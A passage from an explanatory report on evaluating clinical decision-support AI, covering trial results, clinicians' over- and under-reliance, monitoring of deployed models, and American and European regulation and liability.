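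Penda also promoted the tool harder in the earlier study. Colleagues coached officers to use it, and each officer saw how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The later trial added no incentives. It also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its control group had probably just used AI Consult for 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues report that officers with the tool learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If control officers kept that habit, the two groups would have been more alike.

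### Where benefit appeared and where it did not

Other trials published in 2026 also had mixed results. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) covers 21,603 stroke patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. Some hospitals got a system that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments. Within three months, 2.9% of their patients had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of a related cause, compared with 3.9% at the other hospitals (hazard ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.93). Disability and overall deaths did not differ significantly.

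This is the best evidence so far that such a system can prevent serious events, but it is not conclusive. The share of recommended care that patients received rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%, which seems a small increase to explain a quarter fewer events. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes the trial as open-label, so staff knew which hospitals had the system, and as a test of several measures together, so nobody can attribute the result to the AI parts alone.

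*Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (HealthDay, 2026) reports a trial by Xizi Zheng and colleagues, who randomised 30 Chinese primary care centres with 3,390 kidney patients. The decision support system improved neither doctors' behaviour nor patients' outcomes over six months. It may have used fixed rules instead of a learned model. Both groups of centres also had training from kidney specialists, which may have left less for the system to improve.

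In a trial by Kremer and colleagues, 82 doctors diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases with either a certified LLM tool or ordinary search tools. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the LLM and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. Without the comparison group, the LLM would have appeared to raise accuracy by half. The LLM users took 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

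| | What the system did | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Decided how many radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas | Two radiologists | No more than 18% more interval cancers; 44% less reading |
| Stroke, China | Analysed scans and recommended treatment | Usual care | Fewer new vascular events |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Commented on notes for any complaint | Same records without the LLM | No clear difference in treatment failure |
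| Kidney disease, China | Supported primary care decisions | Specialist training alone | No improvement |
| Rheumatology cases | Suggested diagnoses | Ordinary search tools | Same accuracy, faster |

AI helped in MASAI, where its output directly determined the next step, but not in the Kenyan trial, where clinicians could ignore it. That difference may explain the results, but the trials also differed in country, disease, type of model, staff and outcome, and any of these could be the reason. The stroke system also gave recommendations, and its patients had fewer vascular events. The kidney system concentrated on one disease and had no measurable benefit, so a narrow focus is not enough either.

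Korom and colleagues credit Penda's coaching with making AI Consult more effective, because errors fell more after the coaching began. However, Penda had also made the software faster and revised its prompts in the first month, and officers had had time to get used to the tool. A trial could separate these explanations by giving all officers the tool and randomising the coaching. If treatment failures were rarer among the patients of coached officers, Penda would know that the coaching was worth paying for.

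## Whether people rely on the model in the right cases

In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often rejected sound advice from the LLM. Penda could press them to follow the LLM more often, but they would then also follow its wrong advice more often. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires counting both kinds of error.

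### Counting the two errors

Suppose a doctor decides whether 200 moles need a biopsy, with advice from a model that is right 80% of the time:

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Advice is wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines *over-reliance* as the share of a model's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Here that is 24 of 40, or 60%. *Under-reliance* is the share of right predictions that she rejects, here 16 of 160, or 10%. Neither rate can be calculated from her overall agreement with the model, 84%, alone. Her final decisions are right in 144 + 16 = 160 cases, the same number the model gets right without her, because she corrected 16 of its wrong answers and replaced 16 of its right answers with wrong ones.

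The doctor might have made some of the 24 mistakes she had in common with the model even without seeing its advice. To measure *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output uncritically, researchers need her answer from before she saw the advice, or a similar group of doctors working without the model.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between how often people follow advice and how well they can tell good advice from bad. A lecture on the dangers of AI might make the doctor so wary that she rejects half of all advice at random. Her over-reliance would fall from 60% to 50%, but she would also reject 80 right answers, and her accuracy would drop to 50%.

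### Signing off and second reading

If a clinician approves every output, all of the model's errors still reach patients. Her approval adds no safety, and it may do harm if colleagues are less careful because they believe someone has checked the output.

A second reader adds safety if she catches the model's errors without overturning too many of its correct answers. She is more likely to do this if she has information the model lacks, such as from examining the patient, and if she has the time and authority to disagree. Which cases she sees also matters. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 cancers. A radiologist who reads every image before seeing the model's result might find 6 of those 10. If she reads only the images the model flagged, she will find none of them, however skilled she is. Reading every image takes more of her time and produces more false alarms, and someone has to settle her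 disagreements with the model.

### What clinicians say they want and what sways them

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, asked 14 physicians, 6 nurse coordinators and 18 patients about a planned tool for predicting survival with an implanted heart pump. They cared most about whether the estimates were accurate and came from relevant data, and second about whether respected colleagues endorsed the tool. Some physicians wanted an accuracy of about 70% and others about 90%. Nobody asked to understand the mathematics, though one physician said it would be hard to go against his clinical judgement without knowing which variables the estimate was based on.

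Familiarity, team consensus and explanation had large effects on trust in a 2026 vignette study of 275 Spanish health professionals, while stated accuracy had a small effect.

The difference may come partly from the method. In interviews, people describe what they consider good reasons for trust, whereas a vignette study can show what changes their responses. Few doctors would name a colleague's approval as their main reason for trusting a prediction, even if it was. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, also relied on asking professionals directly, and in 41 questionnaires they put clinical validation and bias above explainability.

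But the method cannot be the whole explanation. HPN Online's *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a study in which American adults chose between medical visits with different features, and accuracy outweighed every other feature. The participants were members of the public comparing the AI with medical specialists. In any such study, a feature's effect depends on how much the researchers vary it. Raising a stated accuracy from 85% to 90% will probably sway people less than replacing a model that is worse than a specialist with one that is better.

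Clinicians may also have good reason to discount a percentage given on its own. The physicians in the interviews wanted to know whether a model had worked for patients, devices and surgical teams like their own, which they could not learn from a single percentage. Agreement among colleagues who have used a tool on the same ward might be better evidence, if they have checked its results and are not just trusting each other.

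Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues point out that people with a heavy workload may rely on a machine they do not trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of 57 acute-care clinicians said understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, and 79% considered over-reliance a risk to patients. A hospital cannot learn from either answer whether those clinicians would recognise a wrong output.

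### Showing people when the model errs

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that people work best with an AI if they know its *error boundary*, meaning the kinds of case in which it errs. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested several ways of conveying this. They recruited 272 Americans online, who judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people. A model that was right about 32 of the 40 helped most of them, with different information for different groups:

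| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following a wrong, confident prediction | Odds of following a wrong, unsure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

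The odds are relative to the group that saw only the prediction. Stating the model's overall accuracy made people follow the model more often but did not help them choose when to do so, and their average score stayed just below the 80% they would have got by always agreeing. Confidence figures and results on similar people did help them choose. Participants who saw these displays were more likely to override the model when the display suggested doubt, but also more likely to accept a wrong prediction when the display did not.

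The net benefit therefore depends on how many of a model's errors come with low confidence. Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that half of the errors did. A medical model whose confidence stays high after a change of scanner could have low confidence in far fewer of its errors, and the same display might then make decisions worse. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the experiment to medicine and calls the results on similar cases especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data do not support this. When the model was wrong but confident, people who saw such results followed it more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it somewhat less often than people who saw its confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

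The experiment is also only modest evidence about doctors. Participants needed no expertise and learned after every case whether they had been right, which clinicians seldom do. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the fairest comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. The 2.5-point gain over that group from also seeing results on similar people could easily be due to chance.

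Improving an AI's confidence figures may not be enough. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people who saw the AI's original confidence became better at judging their own accuracy, and their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. For people who saw recalibrated figures, the error did not clearly change (0.062 before and 0.068 after). Perhaps the AI's miscalibration offset the participants' own. A hospital should therefore test a confidence display on its users as well as checking that the figures are well calibrated.

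### Explanations that persuade

An explanation could help a clinician spot an AI's error or make the error more convincing. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August, in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if an LLM also explained it. The explanations also often made them more confident in the wrong answer.

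Physicians were harder to mislead. AI raised their accuracy by 25.8% without an explanation and 17.7% with one, a difference that may be due to chance. But their confidence matched their accuracy better with explanations, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion. Explanations that suit doctors may therefore be unsuitable in an app for patients.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that kidney specialists and obstetricians became more confident with an interpretable AI tool (*p* = 0.018) but not significantly more accurate. The paper presents the added confidence as trust that the clinicians had built by checking the tool's reasoning. But if their accuracy did not improve, the added confidence may only make them slower to change their minds.

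*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counted how often physicians trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones from two systems based on OpenAI's o3 model, one of them agentic. In 314 judgements of each system, physicians trusted a wrong output 49 times with the agentic system and 67 times with the other. They distrusted a right output 5 times with the agentic system and 37 times with the other. Most of the improvement came from physicians rejecting fewer right outputs. The counts probably overstate rejection, because an output counted as trusted only if the physician ranked it first for reliance, so a right output ranked second counted as distrusted.

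### Planted errors

Planting errors in the advice measures over-reliance more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did this in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician.

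Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included the planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group must have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors. So these physicians often resisted bad advice, but much less often than a hospital would want if it relied on them to catch the model's errors.

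The trial attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but its design cannot establish this because the comparison group received good advice rather than none. A physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have done worse than a colleague who was given the right answer. A third group without the LLM would have shown how much of the difference was due to harm from wrong advice and how much to the lack of good advice.

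A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

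The trial did not test the two parts of the remedy separately, though the income experiment suggests that the traffic light produced most of the effect. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other LLMs to detect, because a person inserted them into advice that might otherwise have matched the models' own answers. If a case is hard for all the models, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

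### Loss of skill

Relying on a model could also make clinicians worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight polyps. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

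The study was observational, however. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In the later period they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies *with* AI, which is also below the earlier unassisted rate. A heavier workload or lower-risk patients could explain both declines. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have paid less attention when the usual prompts were missing.

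A better study would randomise doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, and regularly test all of them without it. It should include trainees, who might never acquire a skill that their seniors could recover with practice. The result would matter even to a hospital that plans to keep using AI, because a doctor who can no longer find polyps herself cannot notice the ones the model misses.

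### Can clinicians check the output?

American medical boards hold physicians responsible for any harm from their use of AI, which assumes that physicians can check its output. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides checking an LLM's answer into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. Following a citation is easy, but the last step may require the doctor to work out the answer herself, in which case the LLM has saved her little time.

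He cites a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The cases were simulated, and senior doctors might do better. Reading the model's reasons is not a reliable way to catch errors either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* tested which concepts in a model's explanation had influenced its answer, and found that only 19.2% of the symptoms had.

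Some errors also persist after doctors see the results of treatment. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI sorted patients with a fictitious disease into high and low sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors judged the treatment more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive, both when it worked equally well in the two groups and when it did not work at all. This is weak evidence that doctors defer more to AI than to people, because labels from a human colleague might have misled them just as much. But it suggests that doctors may not learn from experience that a model's categories are useless.

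Clinicians can check a model's output for some tasks but not for others. A pharmacist can look up a drug interaction in a minute. But nobody can check a 12% risk of death for a single patient, because both survival and death are compatible with 12%. Risk estimates can be checked only over many patients, so the hospital has to do it rather than the doctor at the bedside.

Some people conclude that certain tasks would be safer if clinicians did not intervene. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants classified 15 possible skin cancers, first alone and then with an AI. They were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time. If the model improved from 80% to 95% and the doctor with the 200 moles still overrode its right and wrong answers at the same rates, she would correct 4 of its 10 errors but change 19 of its 190 right answers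 to wrong ones. Her accuracy would be 87.5%, well below the model's.

That comparison treats all errors as equal. If the 4 errors she corrected were missed melanomas and the 19 she introduced led to needless biopsies, most patients would want her to intervene. The skin cancer experiment also leaves room for improvement. More than half of the participants correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong, but they had no way to tell which cases those were.

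A hospital can test the model alone, clinicians alone and clinicians using the model on the same cases, and weight each error by the harm it would do, to find out which is safest. If the model does best alone, a clinician who now approves every output could instead read the cases where the model gives no answer and a random sample of the rest, judging the sampled cases before seeing the model's answers.

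## Monitoring, updating and answering for the model

When a hospital tests a model, its users and its effect on patients, the evidence covers only the months of testing. The hospital's patients, records, equipment and treatments keep changing afterwards, so the model can perform worse even if its code stays the same.

Some changes affect the inputs. If a laboratory switches from reporting lactate in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a normal result of 1.5 becomes about 13.5, and a sepsis alert built for the old unit will flag a healthy patient as gravely ill. Other changes affect the disease. A new vaccine makes pneumonia rarer, which lowers the PPV of any model that detects it. A change in record-keeping may affect only the model's measured performance. If doctors order fewer cultures, fewer patients meet the formal definition of sepsis, and more alerts count as false even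 though the same people are ill.

### When a useful alert looks worse

Using a model also changes the data people use to judge it. Suppose the invented alert predicts sepsis early enough for doctors to prevent some cases. In a silent run on 1,000 patients, 40 develop sepsis, and the alert flags 24 of them along with 163 patients who don't develop it. The hospital then switches it on. The next 1,000 patients are like the first, but doctors now treat flagged patients early, so 12 of the 24 flagged patients who would have developed sepsis never do.

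| | Silent run | Alert in use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 28 |
| Of these, flagged | 24 | 12 |
| Of these, not flagged | 16 | 16 |
| Flagged patients who stay free of sepsis | 163 | 175 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 13% | 6% |

Both scores have fallen, even though the model is the same and 12 people have avoided sepsis. If doctors had prevented all 24 cases, both scores would be zero. The alert can also make the scores too high if it prompts doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that are used to define sepsis.

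The total number of cases offers some evidence. If the model had got worse and helped nobody, there would still be 40 cases, 28 of them unflagged. But a mild winter could also lower the total.

Retraining on the new records could harm patients. The records contain many patients with clear warning signs who stayed well because they were treated early, so the retrained model would give such patients lower risk scores, much as the pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Doctors would then stop treating these patients early, and the cases that early treatment had been preventing would occur again.

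The cleanest solution is to withhold the alert for a random sample of patients and judge the model on them. If the sample included 1 patient in 10, the hospital would need 10,000 patients to observe 40 cases. Withholding the alert is hard to justify once there is good evidence that it prevents illness. A hospital could instead introduce the alert one ward at a time, in random order, and use the wards that don't have it yet as the comparison.

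### Why user feedback is not enough

The easiest way to monitor a model is to ask its users to report mistakes. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how little feedback this produced at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital runs an LLM on its own server, and staff use it within the Epic records system, mainly to find information and summarise records. They can rate any reply. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it and left 190 ratings, fewer than one for every 100 replies.

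Of those ratings, 100 were negative, but the hospital can infer almost nothing about the error rate from that count. If 2% of roughly 20,000 replies had contained a serious mistake, there would have been about 400 such replies, and most busy users who noticed a mistake would probably have carried on working without rating the reply. The ratings were also unreliable. One doctor in the pilot rated a reply positively while commenting that it had got the details of an eye operation wrong. Individual complaints can still be valuable. One was traced to pathology results that the system had not indexed correctly, which could have affected many patients.

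Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations, or using a second model to look for unsafe replies. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on doctors' systematic review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an LLM tool in 2024. The LLM had given actively harmful advice in 115 of these encounters (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 encounters, a risk in the clinician's original notes was gone from the final version, a benefit that complaints would never have revealed.

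At Saint-Luc, a monthly review might cover 300 conversations, about a tenth of the total. If the reviewers found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the serious error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take 25 hours a month. Reviewers would also have to read about patients in detail. To protect privacy, Griot and colleagues avoided this in their analysis of the pilot by classifying conversations using only the title and first message.

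### A monitoring plan

For every output, the hospital should log the time, the inputs, the software version, the threshold, what the user saw and what she did next. It should also log the cases where the model produced no output, because users rarely complain about a missing alert they didn't know to expect.

The true outcomes may arrive too late to prevent harm. Interval cancers, for example, can take until the next screening round to appear. The hospital therefore also needs faster measures, even if they are less informative:

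| Available | Sepsis alert | Mammogram reader | Record summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Alerts per 1,000 patients; share of blood results missing | Share of women with high scores | Documents the tool failed to retrieve |
| Within weeks | Doctors' review of random patients with and without alerts | Share of recalled women who have cancer | Omissions and errors in a random sample |
| After months or years | Sepsis cases and deaths per 1,000 patients | Interval cancers | Treatment errors traced to a summary |

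Staff should agree before launch on the limits that trigger an investigation. If the alert normally flags 187 of 1,000 patients a week, chance alone will nearly always keep the weekly count between 150 and 224, which is within three standard deviations of 187. Narrower limits catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. Staff tracking 20 measures would investigate about one false alarm a week if each measure crossed its limits by chance in 5% of weeks, compared with about three a year if the limits were set at three standard deviations.

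Some events should stop the model at once, such as output about the wrong patient or the loss of an essential input. Marcus Schabacker, the head of the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, wants buyers to agree on how they would notice a failing device and who may switch it off (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Whoever has that authority must be reachable at night and must tell the wards when the model is off, because a nurse who doesn't know may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is well.

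An updated model needs its own test. Saint-Luc first tries a new model on MedQA and on the hospital's own standard tasks. Doctors from several specialties, called champions, then use the model in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback. MedQA is a weak test for a tool that mostly summarises records, and the champions may miss rare errors.

A hospital could also run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recent cases. If they disagree on 40, doctors need to review only those 40 to find out which version is better. If the new version is right in 28 of them and the old one in 12, the new version is probably more accurate, but the doctors should still check whether any of its 12 new errors is dangerous. They also need to choose the alert threshold again.

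### What American rules require

In the United States, the rules depend on whether a program counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's non-binding interpretation of the law, explains that software for clinicians escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
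- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

An AI mammogram reader fails the first condition. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision too urgent to leave enough time to review the reasons. Software that advises patients is also a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products.

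The exemption therefore assumes that clinicians with enough time and information will judge the advice for themselves. The planted-error trial in Pakistan casts doubt on this, because even physicians with more than 12 minutes per case often failed to correct wrong advice.

Before a device goes on sale, its maker usually only has to show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The search could have missed unregistered studies. A program that measures bones on an X-ray hardly needs a trial that counts deaths, but a sepsis alert does need evidence about patient outcomes.

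The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets makers seek permission in advance for later changes. The maker submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) explains.

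A plan for a sepsis alert might allow retraining every six months if the new version catches at least 60% of cases. The plan should also specify which records the maker will test on. A version retrained and tested on wards where the alert had prevented sepsis could meet the 60% threshold and still be worse at finding patients who need treatment.

Once a device is on sale, makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. This works poorly for missed alerts, because a sepsis death that follows a missed alert looks like any other sepsis death. More systematic monitoring is only beginning. In August, ECRI (2026) extended its problem-reporting network to errors involving AI, and on 3 December ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

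The FDA has not yet settled its approach to devices built on LLMs. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to gather views on risk, testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. It has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

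### What European rules require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, although some older devices can stay on sale under earlier rules until the end of 2027 or 2028. For all but the lowest-risk software, a commercial manufacturer must present clinical evidence to an independent assessor before launch. After launch, it must keep collecting performance data and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

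Hospitals can build and use their own devices without the independent assessor if they meet the regulation's requirements for safety, performance and quality management. Saint-Luc used this route for its assistant, which it places in the second-lowest of four risk classes, and notified the Belgian medicines agency. The United States has no equivalent framework. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create one for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

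The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs an independent assessment. Before launch, makers must document the data and known limits, build in logging and make human oversight possible. After launch, they must monitor performance. Hospitals must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. As passed, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

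### Acting without a clinician

Regulators have allowed a few models to make narrow decisions alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which decides from photographs of the retina whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. In a study of 900 patients, it was right for 87% of those with more than mild eye disease and for 90% of the others. In 2022 a program called ChestLink received European certification to report chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. Both leave patients with suspected disease to a specialist, so their most dangerous error is to clear someone who is ill. An LLM that ordered drugs could do harm in many more ways, and evidence about one narrow decision would not be enough to justify using one.

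### Who answers for harm

American medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, put the responsibility on the doctor. Under a 2024 policy from their federation, which Ashoo quotes, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The federation accepts that she may be unable to explain how a model reached its output, but still expects her to justify her decision.

There is a case for holding doctors responsible for decisions they make using the software. The patient has an identifiable person to turn to, and a doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to question it. Doctors already answer for decisions they base on laboratory tests that other people ran.

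Ashoo objects that the policy assumes doctors can recognise AI errors, which they often fail to do. He cites a study of junior clinicians in which 13% caught none of the LLM's hallucinations. The comparison with laboratory tests also supports his objection. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, nobody expects the doctor to have noticed, because checking samples is the laboratory's job.

A doctor has even less to check when the model produces nothing. Suppose a hospital's laboratory changes its code for lactate, the sepsis alert stops receiving the results, and a patient dies without an alert sounding. The doctor had no output to question, but the hospital knew about the new code and should have tested the alert. The developer could also have made the program warn staff about missing results.

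It is fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and prevented. A doctor is to blame if she prescribes penicillin on an LLM's advice when the patient's allergy is on the screen in front of her. A developer is to blame if it knew that its alert rarely worked in young adults and didn't disclose this. But when responsibility is divided, each party may blame another while the family waits. The hospital should therefore answer to the patient first and settle with the supplier afterwards, because the hospital chose the model, set the threshold and holds the logs.

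Medical boards decide on licences and courts decide on compensation, and their rules differ between countries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

### What a developer should disclose

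Outsiders can judge a proprietary model without seeing its weights. When a maker seeks the exemption from device regulation for its software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the model and the validation results, whether or not the software is proprietary. In one FDA example, the maker of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram discloses that the training data covered 100,000 cases from ten sites, but not how the cases were distributed across sites and patient groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA considers this too little information for a doctor to review the advice independently.

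Buyers should ask for the same information about regulated devices, along with the definition of the outcome, the results and number of patients for each site and subgroup, and a dated list of versions. With Epic's first sepsis alert, knowing about the billing codes and the antibiotic orders would have warned a careful buyer, and Epic could have disclosed both without revealing the model's weights.

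Even when a maker discloses information about its model, buyers still depend on the maker's own tests. A hospital should insist on a contract that lets independent researchers run the model on cases the maker has never seen and publish the results, including bad ones. If the maker is worried about revealing trade secrets, the researchers can send cases to the model and receive only its outputs, which are enough to count its errors.
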